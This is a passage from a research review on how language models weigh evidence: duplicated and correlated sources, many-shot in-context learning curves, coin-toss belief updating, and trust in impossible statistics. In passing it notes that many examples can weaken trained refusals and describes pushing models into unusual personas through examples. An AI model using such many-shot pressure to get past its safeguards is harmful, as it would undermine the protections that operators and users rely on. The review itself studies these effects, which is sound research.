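| Lies spread by rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies spread by rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
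| Lies from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The first row overstates the filter's success, because the filter uses the same text comparison that identified those chains of copies. The rows for rewrites don't have this problem. Llama lost 10 points on true claims because repetition had also made it more likely to accept those.

The filter cannot detect two sources that agree on a lie and write it up separately, because neither copies the other. It also misses most ordinary borrowing. When journalists based separate articles on the same press release or agency story, the names-and-figures test recognised only 17% of the pairs, because journalists usually add material of their own.

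A simple count works much worse than the judge. In the simulated stream, a rule that accepted any claim with three reports let in every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims, because many true claims had appeared in only one article.

### How much can one source be worth?

Comparing the texts of reports cannot always show whether the reports are independent. Bara (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* with two reports that agree on a yes-or-no question, each right 70% of the time. Both answers are equally likely beforehand. Given the reports, the answer they support has a probability of 70% if one report is a copy of the other, and 84% if they are independent. The same two texts could appear in either case, so a reader who sees only the texts must give the same probability in both and will be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

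Similarity between texts can be a useful clue that reports share a source, as in the names-and-figures test, but it can also fail badly. In one of Bara's experiments, a program grouped reports by how similar their explanations were. Changing only the style of the explanations changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while increasing the actual number of sources from one to four changed it by 0.04. The styles were deliberately artificial, so the experiment shows how this method can fail but doesn't estimate how often it does.

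Bara defines a redundant report without reference to its wording. Let Θ be the unknown fact, R the reports a reader already has and Z a new report. Z is redundant if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about Θ, on average, for someone who already knows R. A redundant report adds an apparent source but no new information about Θ, much like a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. An article with new wording and arguments is redundant if the earlier reports already contained everything it reveals about Θ. A report that matches an earlier one word for word can still add information if its author investigated separately.

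The same measure puts a ceiling on what one source can contribute. Let E be a piece of evidence, such as a company's accounts, and Y any number of reports written from E alone. Then

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

No matter how many analysts write about the accounts, their reports together can't contain more information about the company than the accounts do. A second report may still be worth reading, because the first analyst may have overlooked or misread something.

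For numerical estimates, this is the same limit as the one on the effective number of sources, because averaging estimates from more readers evens out the readers' own mistakes but leaves the source's error in place.

The ceiling is even lower if readers tend to make the same mistakes. Bara had a small language model read memos about fictional companies, up to 32 times each, and estimate the companies' revenue. The model's mistakes on different readings of the same memo correlated at about 0.72. On these figures, even an unlimited number of readings of one memo is worth only about 1.2 independent reports. Shared mistakes are also a concern for panels of model judges.

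A formula that pooled the readings as if they were independent became badly overconfident as more were added. Its 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one reading and 26% of the time with 32. No language model combined the reports in this experiment, so it shows how much overconfidence results from ignoring dependence, but not whether models ignore it.

### Six reports with an exact answer

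Reports that share a source often deserve some weight, but less than independent ones. To test whether models give such reports the right weight, Shao and colleagues built a problem in which that weight can be calculated.

In Shao and colleagues' task, a hidden state is either 0 or 1, and the prompt gives its starting probability. Each of two sources reads the state correctly with probability a, then issues three reports, each of which reverses that reading with probability e. The researchers chose a and e so that any single report is right 65% of the time, while the correlation between errors in reports from the same source is 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. The prompt contains all these numbers and names the source of each report, so Bayes' rule gives an exact answer.

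At a correlation of 0.3, for example, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199. If all three reports from a source say that the state is 1, their joint Bayes factor is

[a(1−e)³ + (1−a)e³] / [(1−a)(1−e)³ + ae³] = 2.87

A single report has a Bayes factor of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. The three reports together have a Bayes factor of 2.87, whose logarithm is 1.70 times that of 1.86, so they provide as much evidence as 1.70 independent reports. The second report adds as much evidence as 0.53 of an independent report, and the third adds only 0.18.

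| Correlation | Worth of three agreeing reports from one source | Worth implied by Claude Haiku 5.5's answers | Correct probability if all six reports agree, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.91 | 97.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 89.2% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 82.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.91 | 77.5% |

When the correlation is 0, the three reports have the same source label but their errors are independent, so each report counts in full. A reader who discounts them because of the label gives them too little weight.

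Before receiving any advice about dependence between reports, two of the models were almost always correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave a probability within 0.1 percentage points of the correct one in 2,974 of 2,976 problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 2,975. When a report was a labelled copy or paraphrase of an earlier one, neither model gave it any extra weight, however it was worded.

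The cheaper models from the same companies did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted agreeing reports at every level of correlation, and at full correlation it gave three copies of one observation almost as much weight as three separate observations. GPT-6 Luna often gave agreeing reports too little weight. It repeated the starting probability in about half its answers, and at the two middle levels it treated three agreeing reports as worth less than one. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B, overcounted even more than Haiku at full correlation, treating the three reports as worth 3.4 and 5.5 separate ones, respectively.

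Reasoning may explain part of the gap between the models. Opus and Sol could reason before they answered, while Haiku and Luna ran with that feature off. In a later run, the prompt discouraged Haiku from writing out its working, and the number of problems it got almost exactly right fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

### Why "count each source once" can backfire

Shao and colleagues then gave the models a common piece of advice. The models were to use only the earliest report from each source, treat it as right 65% of the time, and ignore the others. Opus and Sol followed this rule exactly in all 2,976 problems. Their answers had been correct before, so the rule could only make them worse, and it did at every correlation below 1.

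If all six reports agree, the rule gives 77.5% whatever the correlation, because it uses only one report from each source. That is correct when each source has merely repeated itself. When the reports err independently, the answer should be 97.6%, and the rule ignores four informative reports. It also loses information when a source's reports disagree, because it keeps only the earliest, which may differ from the rest.

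The next table gives the typical error, which is the root-mean-square difference between the model's probability and the correct one, in percentage points.

| Correlation | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, told to count once | Haiku 5.5, no instruction | Haiku 5.5, told to count once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| 1 | 0 | 18 | 3 |

Haiku became less accurate at low correlations and more accurate at high ones, where its overcounting had been a bigger error than the rule's undercounting. When the reports were independent, Luna's typical error fell slightly, from 28 points to 25, even though it rarely followed the instruction. The instruction seems to have helped Luna mainly by moving its estimates away from the starting probability. Ranking the models only by whether they obeyed the rule would therefore have put them in the wrong order, with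 Opus and Sol first and Luna last.

Other versions of the advice are less harmful. Taking the majority of each source's three reports, instead of the earliest one, would cut the rule's average squared error for independent reports from 0.045 to 0.019. Shao and colleagues also tried using a note to ask the models to avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note made almost no difference to Opus and Sol, which had nothing to correct, but at full correlation it helped Haiku far less than the strict rule did.

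The filter that shows one report per chain discards evidence in the same way. This does little harm because near-identical articles seldom contain separate observations. But if the filter were applied to all reports from the same institution, it could do as much harm as the instruction.

Readers of real documents rarely know the correlation between two reports' errors. In an exploratory run, Shao and colleagues withheld a, e and the correlation, and described the dependence only in words, as one of four levels. Opus and Sol had both matched the full-information answer in all 998 problems when given the numbers. With only the description, Opus matched it in 319 and Sol in 435. Both models still gave agreeing reports less weight when the description indicated more dependence. Their near-perfect scores with the numbers therefore show that they can do the calculation, which is only part of what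 a reader of real documents needs.

### Recognising a shared source without discounting it

Clinical trials have registration numbers, so readers can often tell whether two medical reports share a source. One trial may produce a main paper and several later analyses of the same patients. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether models distinguish papers on the same trial from papers on separate trials.

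One of their claims is that the drug erenumab reduces how often people have migraines. The model first reads the main paper from the STRIVE trial. The possible additions are a later analysis of STRIVE and the main paper from ARISE, a different trial. In the recognition task, the model sees both additions and has to pick the one that adds independent evidence. In the assessment task, run in a separate conversation, it sees the STRIVE paper with only one of the additions and fills in a form about the evidence as a whole, including a field for whether there is independent corroboration.

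OpenAI's GPT-5.5 picked the separate trial in all ten attempts for each of three medical claims. But on the form, it marked the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 attempts. It handled repeated and unchanged evidence correctly in all 45 attempts across nine claims.

Among four small open models, Qwen3-4B recognised the separate trial for all three claims but miscounted in both cases where its form was usable. Ministral-3-8B also recognised the trial but miscounted for one claim. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B were right in only half of their recognition attempts, as they would be if they always picked the addition in the same position. Several comparisons are missing because the smaller models returned many forms that failed the format checks.

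Krishna and colleagues then displayed the trial numbers and told the models to group papers by trial before judging. On two further claims, about HIV treatment and lung cancer, this reduced GPT-5.5's errors from four in five attempts to none, and the model still credited the separate trial every time. Qwen and Gemma made the error in every attempt with or without the instruction. Similarly, in Metales and colleagues' experiment, the most capable judge responded to information about origins, while small judges largely did not.

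The gap between recognising a shared source and taking it into account may be smaller than it looks. The recognition prompt states that another paper on the same trial is not independent, but the prompt for the form doesn't define "independent corroboration", so GPT-5.5 may have understood the phrase more loosely there. The form also records only a yes or a no, so it doesn't show how much more confident the second paper made the model. Some increase would be justified, since a later analysis can add detail. Repeating the same prompt five times shows that a response is stable, but the main result is based on only three medical claims.

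In a larger experiment that separates the same two abilities, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models 500 invented scenarios in which sources disagree, and varied whether the reports rested on separate observations or on a single one. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 55 and Kimi-K2.6's by 27, but changed those of GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B by less than one point. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, also report signs that most models are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources.

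A model could take independence into account and still show a near-zero effect in this design. The models had to choose between two answers, so a shift in confidence that didn't change the choice would not have shown up in the results. The scenarios also varied how often each source had been right in the past, and GPT-6 Sol switched sides every time Zhang and colleagues swapped the sources' track records. When track records determine a model's choice this completely, other factors can have little effect on it. GPT-6.1 Sol, a later version, discounted shared sources almost perfectly in Shao and colleagues' problems, where every source was equally reliable and the prompt gave the correlation.

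## How far does each further example move a model?

A second example of a rule usually adds evidence, even though a second report of the same fact may not. Suppose a prompt shows that 3 becomes 10 and 5 becomes 16. Many rules fit these two pairs, and a third pair, 8 and 25, eliminates some of them. A model that learns the rule from such pairs, without any change to its parameters, is doing in-context learning, which is called many-shot when the prompt contains dozens to thousands of examples. More examples are a legitimate reason to update, so the test is whether the model updates by the right amount on each one.

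### From ten examples to a thousand

*MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 693 short functions from programming exercises. Each model received between 4 and 2,048 input–output pairs from a function, with randomly generated inputs, and had to give the output for a new input. Accuracy rose with the number of pairs at first, but in most models it stopped rising at 256 pairs or fewer. The models still had room for more pairs in the prompt at that point, and even the best of them, OpenAI's o1-mini, was right less than 70% of the time.

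More pairs also make a longer prompt, so Yan and colleagues checked whether the content of the new pairs mattered. They gave five models 16 different pairs and filled the rest of the prompt with copies of them. New pairs led to higher accuracy than copies, and the advantage grew with the number of pairs, except in Mistral-Large-2, which gained almost nothing from new ones. Most of these models were therefore learning from the content of the examples, not just reacting to a longer prompt. Beyond 512 pairs, however, the advantage shrank, even in Gemini models that accept much longer prompts. Yan and colleagues conclude that too many different pairs distract a model.

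The plateau comes at different points in different tasks. In *MatheMagic* (2025), which tests mathematics with made-up rules, GPT-5 improved until about 32 examples and then levelled off. Llama 3 8B's accuracy reached 32.7%, then dropped sharply after 128 examples. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (De Wynter, 2025) tested four models on nine tasks, such as deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of zeros. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, though the experiment did not go beyond 100.

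De Wynter also replaced the instructions with random words. With few examples, accuracy was sometimes zero, but with many it came close to what the models achieved with real instructions. We would expect this from Bayes' rule, because an instruction appears once and adds a fixed amount of evidence about the task, while the evidence from examples keeps growing until the instruction hardly matters.

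The choice of examples also matters less in long prompts. Across 18 datasets, *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) found that sophisticated ways of selecting examples gave no significant improvement over picking them at random. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found that retrieving suitable examples for each question helped a lot in short prompts but less in long ones. A large random set already contains many of the examples that a careful selector would have chosen, so these results don't mean that volume has replaced quality.

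### Two formulas for the learning curve

If we knew how a model's answers change with the number of examples, we could test it on ten and predict what it will do after a thousand. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared several formulas for this purpose. The simplest is a power law:

loss after n examples = C n^(−a) + K

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct next answer, so lower is better. K is the loss that remains no matter how many examples the model sees. C is how far the loss is above K after one example, and a determines how quickly that gap shrinks. If a is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the gap. The power law describes the shape of the curve but does not explain why it has that shape.

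The Bayesian law starts from an explanation. It assumes that the model knows several tasks from its training, is unsure which one the prompt demonstrates, and applies Bayes' rule to each example. The probability of the correct next answer after n examples is then

p = [ρ₁P₁^(vn+1) + ρ₀P₀^(vn+1)] / [ρ₁P₁^(vn) + ρ₀P₀^(vn)]

Here ρ₁ is the probability of the demonstrated task before any examples, and ρ₀ is that of the alternatives. P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities of a correct example under each. The efficiency v allows an example to count for more or less than one full update. The whole expression is an average of P₁ and P₀, weighted by how probable each task is by then. Those weights follow from the log-odds of the demonstrated task:

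log-odds after n examples = log(ρ₁/ρ₀) + v n log(P₁/P₀)

Every example therefore adds the same amount of evidence. Suppose the demonstrated task starts with a probability of 1%, v is 1, and P₁ is three times P₀, so that each example has a Bayes factor of 3. The task's probability rises to 8% after two examples, 45% after four and 88% after six.

Arora and colleagues fitted both laws to small models they had trained on artificial sequences, then to seven public models from the Gemma and Llama families with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The table gives the typical error of each law as a percentage of the average probability it had to match.

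| Test | Power law | Bayesian law |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, fitted to the whole curve | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| Small models, predicted from the first 5% of the curve | 6.2% | 4.9% |
| Public models, fitted to the curve | 16.8% | 16.3% |

In the small models, the Bayesian law was better at predicting results on long prompts from results on short ones. In the public models, the difference between the two laws was not statistically significant, and an S-shaped curve not based on Bayesian theory had a slightly lower average error than either law. So Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners. A good fit shows only that a model's answers are compatible with Bayesian updating.

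### How slow growth in evidence produces a sudden change

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, kept the Bayesian framework but let later examples count for less. In their formula, the logarithm of the Bayes factor grows as N^(1−a) instead of in proportion to N:

log-odds after N examples = b + γ N^(1−a)

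Here b is the starting log-odds, γ is the amount the first example adds, and a is the discount on later examples. If a is 0, every example adds the same amount, as in the Bayesian law. If a is 0.5, evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples, N, so 100 examples provide 10 times as much evidence as one, and the hundredth adds about a twentieth of what the first did.

In this illustration, the formula gives the probability that a model adopts a behaviour shown in the examples, with a = 0.5, b = −4 and γ = 0.5.

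| Examples | Evidence from the examples (log-odds) | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 16 | 2 | 12% |
| 64 | 4 | 50% |
| 144 | 6 | 88% |
| 256 | 8 | 98% |

Each row adds two units of log-odds, and each addition takes more examples than the last: 16, then 48, 80 and 112. The probability rises by 10 percentage points in the first step, 38 in each of the two middle steps, and 10 in the last. The evidence grows smoothly, and the rise in the middle looks sudden because log-odds have been converted into probabilities. Someone who tested this model with up to 16 examples would rarely see the behaviour and might not expect it to dominate at 144.

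The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds reach zero, at

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−a))

In the example, N* is 8², or 64 examples. Because of the exponent, a modest change in the starting point shifts this threshold considerably. If b were −5 instead of −4, N* would be 100.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, and also on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They asked each model whether a statement was something it would say. The prompt also included earlier questions, answered as a persona the model would not normally adopt, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. The model's probability of answering as the persona followed the predicted S-shaped curve, and the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities across five personas was 0.98.

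This figure is weaker evidence about long prompts than it may seem. Bigelow and colleagues also varied steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to push it towards a behaviour. Steering changed b by a roughly constant amount, whatever the number of examples. The predictions were for steering strengths they had left out when fitting the formula, not for larger numbers of examples. They also chose behaviours they expected models to pick up almost completely within 128 examples. We don't know whether the same curve would hold for a thousand examples or for much larger models.

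Whether the discount is a mistake is also debatable. If the examples were independent given the task, a should be 0, and a model with a higher value would give later examples too little weight. But examples in one prompt usually come from one author and may share that author's quirks, which would justify some discount. Either way, N^(1−a) grows without limit if a is below 1, so enough examples will outweigh any starting point, whereas the effect of identical copies of a claim levels off. Large numbers of examples can also weaken a model's trained refusals.

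### Do wrong examples lose their influence?

Real collections of examples contain mistakes, and longer prompts usually contain more of them. In prompts with 64, 256 or 1,024 input-output pairs, Yan and colleagues replaced between 1 in 64 and 3 in 4 of the outputs with outputs that belonged to other inputs. Accuracy fell only slightly when fewer than 1 in 8 pairs were wrong, and the models still gave many correct answers when 3 in 4 were. Warning the models about errors, or telling them the exact number, usually made no significant difference.

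*From Compression to Expression* (2025) reports similar robustness, with performance largely unaffected until more than 40% of the examples were wrong. It also reports that a single wrong example disturbed the model's internal representation of the task most at the next example, and that the disturbance faded as more correct examples followed.

Adding more pairs therefore reduces the influence of a single wrong example, but not that of a constant share of wrong examples. For a given share, Yan and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same with 64, 256 and 1,024 pairs. When 3 in 4 pairs are wrong, going from 64 pairs to 1,024 raises the number of correct ones from 16 to 256. That should have helped, because the correct pairs all fit the same rule while the wrong ones fit no particular rule. The models apparently responded to the proportion of correct pairs and made little use of their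 number, much as Griffin and Tversky's participants did with coin spins. The plateau may explain part of this, since accuracy had mostly stopped rising by 256 pairs even without errors.

A model can, however, learn a mistake that its examples consistently share. In one of Bigelow and colleagues' tests, the examples labelled the sentiment of financial news with the meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative" systematically switched. The more examples Llama-3.1-8B saw, the more it used the switched labels. This was reasonable, because consistent examples are evidence of what the prompt's writer wants, even if they contradict ordinary usage. But a model that learns this way will also learn consistent errors that the writer didn't intend.

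### How many coin tosses is a belief worth?

Two readers can give the same probability but need different amounts of evidence to change their estimates. A reader who began with no view about a coin's bias should put the chance of heads at 50% after seeing one head in two tosses, and also after seeing 20 heads in 40. One more head should raise the first estimate to 60% but the second only to 51%. To find out how many examples a model has in effect counted, an experimenter therefore has to add new evidence and see how far its estimate moves.

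In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models of 8 to 397 billion parameters. The prompt described a coin of unknown bias and presented earlier tosses either as a record, which listed every outcome in order as H or T, or as a summary, which gave only the numbers of heads, tails and total tosses. The order of the tosses is irrelevant to the bias, so both forms contain the same evidence. For k heads in n tosses, the correct probability of heads on the next toss is (k+1)/(n+2).

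Li and colleagues then added m new tosses, usually 16, of which either 25% or 75% were heads. Across many prompts, they fitted the model's new estimate to the share of heads in the old tosses, π, and in the new ones, κ:

new estimate = c + Aπ + Sκ

A measures how much of the old evidence remains in the estimate, and S measures how strongly the new evidence affects it. From these they calculated the worth in observations, the number of new observations that the existing belief counts for:

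w = m × A/S

After 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the correct values are A = 64/82 and S = 16/82, which give w = 64. Using the ratio helps because a model that keeps all its estimates too close to 50% shrinks A and S by the same factor and still gets the right w.

Li and colleagues asked for the estimate in two ways, as the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses and as the probability of heads on the next toss. The two answers should be equivalent. The table shows how many observations the 64 actual ones effectively counted as when the six Qwen models answered without reasoning, so every figure should be 64.

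| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, 64 observations had the effect of 20 to 53 when presented as a record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. Larger models were no more accurate, as the values were off by an average factor of 2.5 in the three largest and 2.1 in those with up to 32 billion parameters. When the question was about the next toss, records and summaries had similar effects on the largest models, but these were at most half as large as they should have been.

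A more direct comparison leads to the same conclusion. Li and colleagues chose cases where a model gave nearly the same next-toss estimate after a record of 64 tosses as after a summary of 64 tosses, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six smaller models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8-27B it moved 2.5 times as far after the record, and in Qwen3-32B it moved equally far in both cases.

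The form of the evidence can matter more than its amount. In Qwen3-32B, rewriting 64 tosses as a summary raised their worth from 24 to 128 when the question was about the next 100 tosses. By contrast, in the three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary of 64 tosses was worth only 0.7 to 3.5 times as much as a summary of 8, depending on the model and the question. Sixteen new tosses also moved the estimates of several models about twice as far when the prompt gave their totals as when it listed them.

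The amount of evidence did sometimes matter. When the question was about the next 100 tosses, the weight Qwen3.8-27B gave a summary rose about fifteenfold between 8 and 64 tosses, which was too much. The nine models lack a stable relation between how much evidence they have seen and how firmly they hold the resulting estimate.

Li and colleagues suggest that the models form a new estimate from the parts of the text they attend to each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence, so the text's layout and the question's wording both affect the result. To test this, the researchers prevented Llama-3.1-8B from attending to the first 48 tosses in a record of 64 when it predicted the next one. The model had processed the last 16 tosses with the earlier ones in view, so a stored count could have survived, but the record's influence on the prediction fell to 34% of its previous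 level, and its worth fell to 29%.

### Writing out the count

If the problem is that the text never states the count, a model should do better when it writes the count down. Li and colleagues let three of the Qwen models (27, 32 and 122 billion parameters) reason before answering. The models wrote down the old totals, added the new tosses and calculated a proportion. Sixty-four observations were then worth 58 to 67, whether given as a record or a summary. When the same models answered the next-toss question directly, 64 observations were worth 17 to 30 as a record and 16 to 107 as a summary.

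The models relied on the written count even when it was wrong. In one case, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that contained 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. Counting also took many tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. With a record of 64 tosses, the typical response used between about 1,900 and 11,100 tokens, more than twice as many as with a summary.

Three closed models came much closer to the correct value. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning switched off, treated 64 observations as worth 58 to 64, whether they were given as records or summaries. Claude Opus 5.5 treated them as worth 66, but its reasoning can't be switched off, and it reasoned on nearly every prompt. GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning, treated them as worth 67 to 72 when given as records but only 39 to 49 when given as summaries. Outsiders can't see how these models arrive at a reply, so it is unclear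 whether they differ from the open models in how they store evidence or in how much they compute before answering.

The results suggest that when a model answers directly, replacing its long history with a summary may leave its answers unchanged but make it revise them too easily or too reluctantly when it gets new information. The error went in different directions in different models, so no single correction would work for all of them.

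Coin tosses are also unusually well suited to written reasoning, because the numbers of heads and tails contain all the evidence. The functions in Yan and colleagues' experiment have no such totals. Most models in that experiment were less accurate when required to reason before answering, and the drop in accuracy grew with the number of examples.

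## Does stronger evidence move models more than weaker evidence?

Stronger evidence should move a reader more than weaker evidence, even when the amount is the same. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, looked for this effect using text from real web pages. They used GPT-4 to write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether electric cars are really green, and Google to find paragraphs supporting each answer. Five models then answered the questions, each time from one paragraph that supported yes and one that supported no. A paragraph's win rate is how often a model sided with it when it was paired with each of at least five opposing paragraphs, in both orders.

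Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs to see which changes raised their win rate. Adding scientific references or a more confident tone either made no difference or lowered it. Adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, even though the sentence contained no evidence. Preferring a relevant paragraph is sensible, but the edit didn't make the argument any stronger. The models were also poor at predicting what would convince them. When they rated single paragraphs from 1 to 5, the ratings had little to do with the paragraphs' win rates.

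References and tone are only signs of good evidence, and the experiment did not directly measure how strong the arguments were. All five models it tested are now obsolete, and later work found different results. Newer models respond strongly to a description of a scientific method, but they also accept statistics that the method could not have produced.

### Sound methods with impossible statistics

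Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, had six models read a workplace group chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, then give an estimate of their own. The number was a company's customer retention, the return on its advertising or the prevalence of a disease. One of the four, the focal source, presented its claim in six different ways. A source preference index measures its influence:

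index = (model's estimate − consensus) / (focal source's claim − consensus)

The consensus is the average of the other sources that take a side. An index of 0 means the model's answer matched the consensus, and 1 means it matched the focal source. In one chat, the consensus was about 82% retention, and the focal source, an analyst, estimated 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's final estimate was 52% to 55%, which gives an index of 0.82 to 0.91.

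The table lists the six presentations. The percentages come from a separate test in which the models named the source they would rely on most instead of giving an estimate. No other source agreed with the focal one.

| What the focal source offers | How often models named it most credible (average of six) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A bare claim | 20% | 7–36% |
| A plausible method and valid statistics | 95% | 78–100% |
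| A plausible method without statistics | 87% | 62–98% |
| A plausible method and impossible statistics | 90% | 76–100% |
| Unsuitable jargon and statistics | 38% | 26–78% |
| Unsuitable jargon without statistics | 33% | 16–64% |

The impossible statistics contradict the study the source describes. For customer retention, the source reports a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, but sampling error alone would make it about 4 points wide. The jargon consists of technical terms that don't fit the subject.

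The models could usually tell a suitable method from empty jargon. Jargon, with or without statistics, influenced their estimates about as little as a bare claim did. When a lone source gave a plausible method with valid statistics, its index ranged from 0.24 in Qwen 32B to 0.72 in Sonnet. The models were much worse at telling valid statistics from impossible ones. Adding impossible statistics to a plausible method raised the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did, though it should not have raised it at all.

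Claude Opus 4.5 named the focal source as most credible less often with impossible statistics (84% of trials) than without statistics (97%). But the index for its estimates was nearly the same with impossible statistics (0.67) as with valid ones (0.68). Similarly, the less knowledgeable students in Wood and colleagues' experiment could tell which arguments were better but did not change their opinions accordingly.

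Models fail partly because they don't use a skill they have. When Pradhan and Goley showed each model the claim alone and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of its reviews. Five of the six identified an implausibly high correlation in the disease scenario at least 75% of the time. In the advertising scenario, where the flaw was a p-value smaller than the test could produce, no model identified it more than 23% of the time, so the models mostly lacked the skill there. The review prompt also both removes the other sources and explicitly asks for a check, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

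In the group chat, some models also identified the flaw. In the retention scenario, the three Claude models questioned the interval in 15% to 29% of their reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers. They still endorsed the source in about half to three quarters of those cases. Sonnet called the interval suspicious, but then wrote "Give significant weight to Andre's quantitative analysis".

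Two of the models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1, seem to lose information about whether the statistics are valid when the claim appears in the group chat. Pradhan and Goley trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on one scenario and tested it on another. When the claim stood alone, the probe separated valid from impossible statistics with scores of 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though it often swapped the two labels. In the group chat, those scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56, while a similar probe for sound methods and jargon still scored 0.83 and 0.92.

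### A convincing method against a majority

The experiment also varied how many other sources shared the focal source's position, from none to three. Pradhan and Goley report that, whatever the pattern of agreement, adding a valid method and statistics turned the focal source from the weakest in the conversation into the dominant one. Adding impossible statistics had nearly as large an effect. Words describing the method strongly influenced the early layers of the network, but consensus among the sources weakened that influence in the later layers.

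A lone source with a convincing method could therefore outweigh the sources that disagreed with it. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a second copy of a table was enough to outweigh a more credible source, but only that source's name indicated its credibility. We can't tell whether the models in the group chat gave the method too much weight compared with the majority, because one careful study may well deserve more weight than three opinions, and nobody can calculate the right answer for these scenarios.

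### Can instructions make models check the numbers?

A general instruction to evaluate all sources critically had no meaningful effect. Pradhan and Goley then tried a checklist that named the exact flaws to look for, such as overly narrow confidence intervals. The table shows the source preference index with and without the checklist.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
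| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |

The checklist prompt made models somewhat more discerning, since the gap between their trust in valid and impossible statistics widened in all six, from at most 0.10 to between 0.11 and 0.28. Pradhan and Goley conclude instead that prompting makes models sceptical of everything, and Sonnet's trust in valid statistics did also fall sharply. The checklist is impractical because whoever writes it has to know the flaw in advance. A more realistic instruction, to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, widened the gap substantially only in Opus, from 0.01 to 0.20.

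### Answers that models reject and then adopt

The same gap between judging evidence and using it appears on puzzles with checkable answers, where the right judgment is not in doubt. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families. One set of puzzles asks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a list of logical conditions. Such a combination is hard to find but easy to check.

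Each model judged whether faulty combinations were valid and, in a separate task, tried to solve the puzzle after a user or a tool had proposed one of those combinations. When the models could write out their working, 11 of the 12 rejected at least 90% of the faulty combinations, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. But when they solved the puzzles, they adopted 93% to 100% of the combinations they had rejected, with Qwen3-32B adopting all of them after rejecting every faulty combination in the judging task.

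The models had not seen their own verdicts when they solved the puzzles, so they did not knowingly contradict themselves. They may not have done the check. When they had to judge a whole combination in one word, ten of the 12 were no better than chance, which suggests they needed to write out the working. Most models seldom did so unprompted. In later tests on physics and molecular biology, they could use up to 4,096 tokens per problem, but ten of the 12 typically used 33 or fewer. Gemma-4-31B was the exception. It adopted 45% of wrong answers when its working was shortest and 21% when it was longest. When it had to answer briefly, it adopted 93%.

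Another possible reason is that the models had no better answer to give. Ministral-3B, for example, could solve only 2.6% of the logic puzzles without help. A model still shouldn't give an answer it can recognise as wrong, but this limitation makes the 93% to 100% figures a poor guide to other tasks. In a genetics task about inheritance in families, Gemma-4-31B adopted only 18% of the wrong answers it had rejected and replaced 80% with its own solutions.

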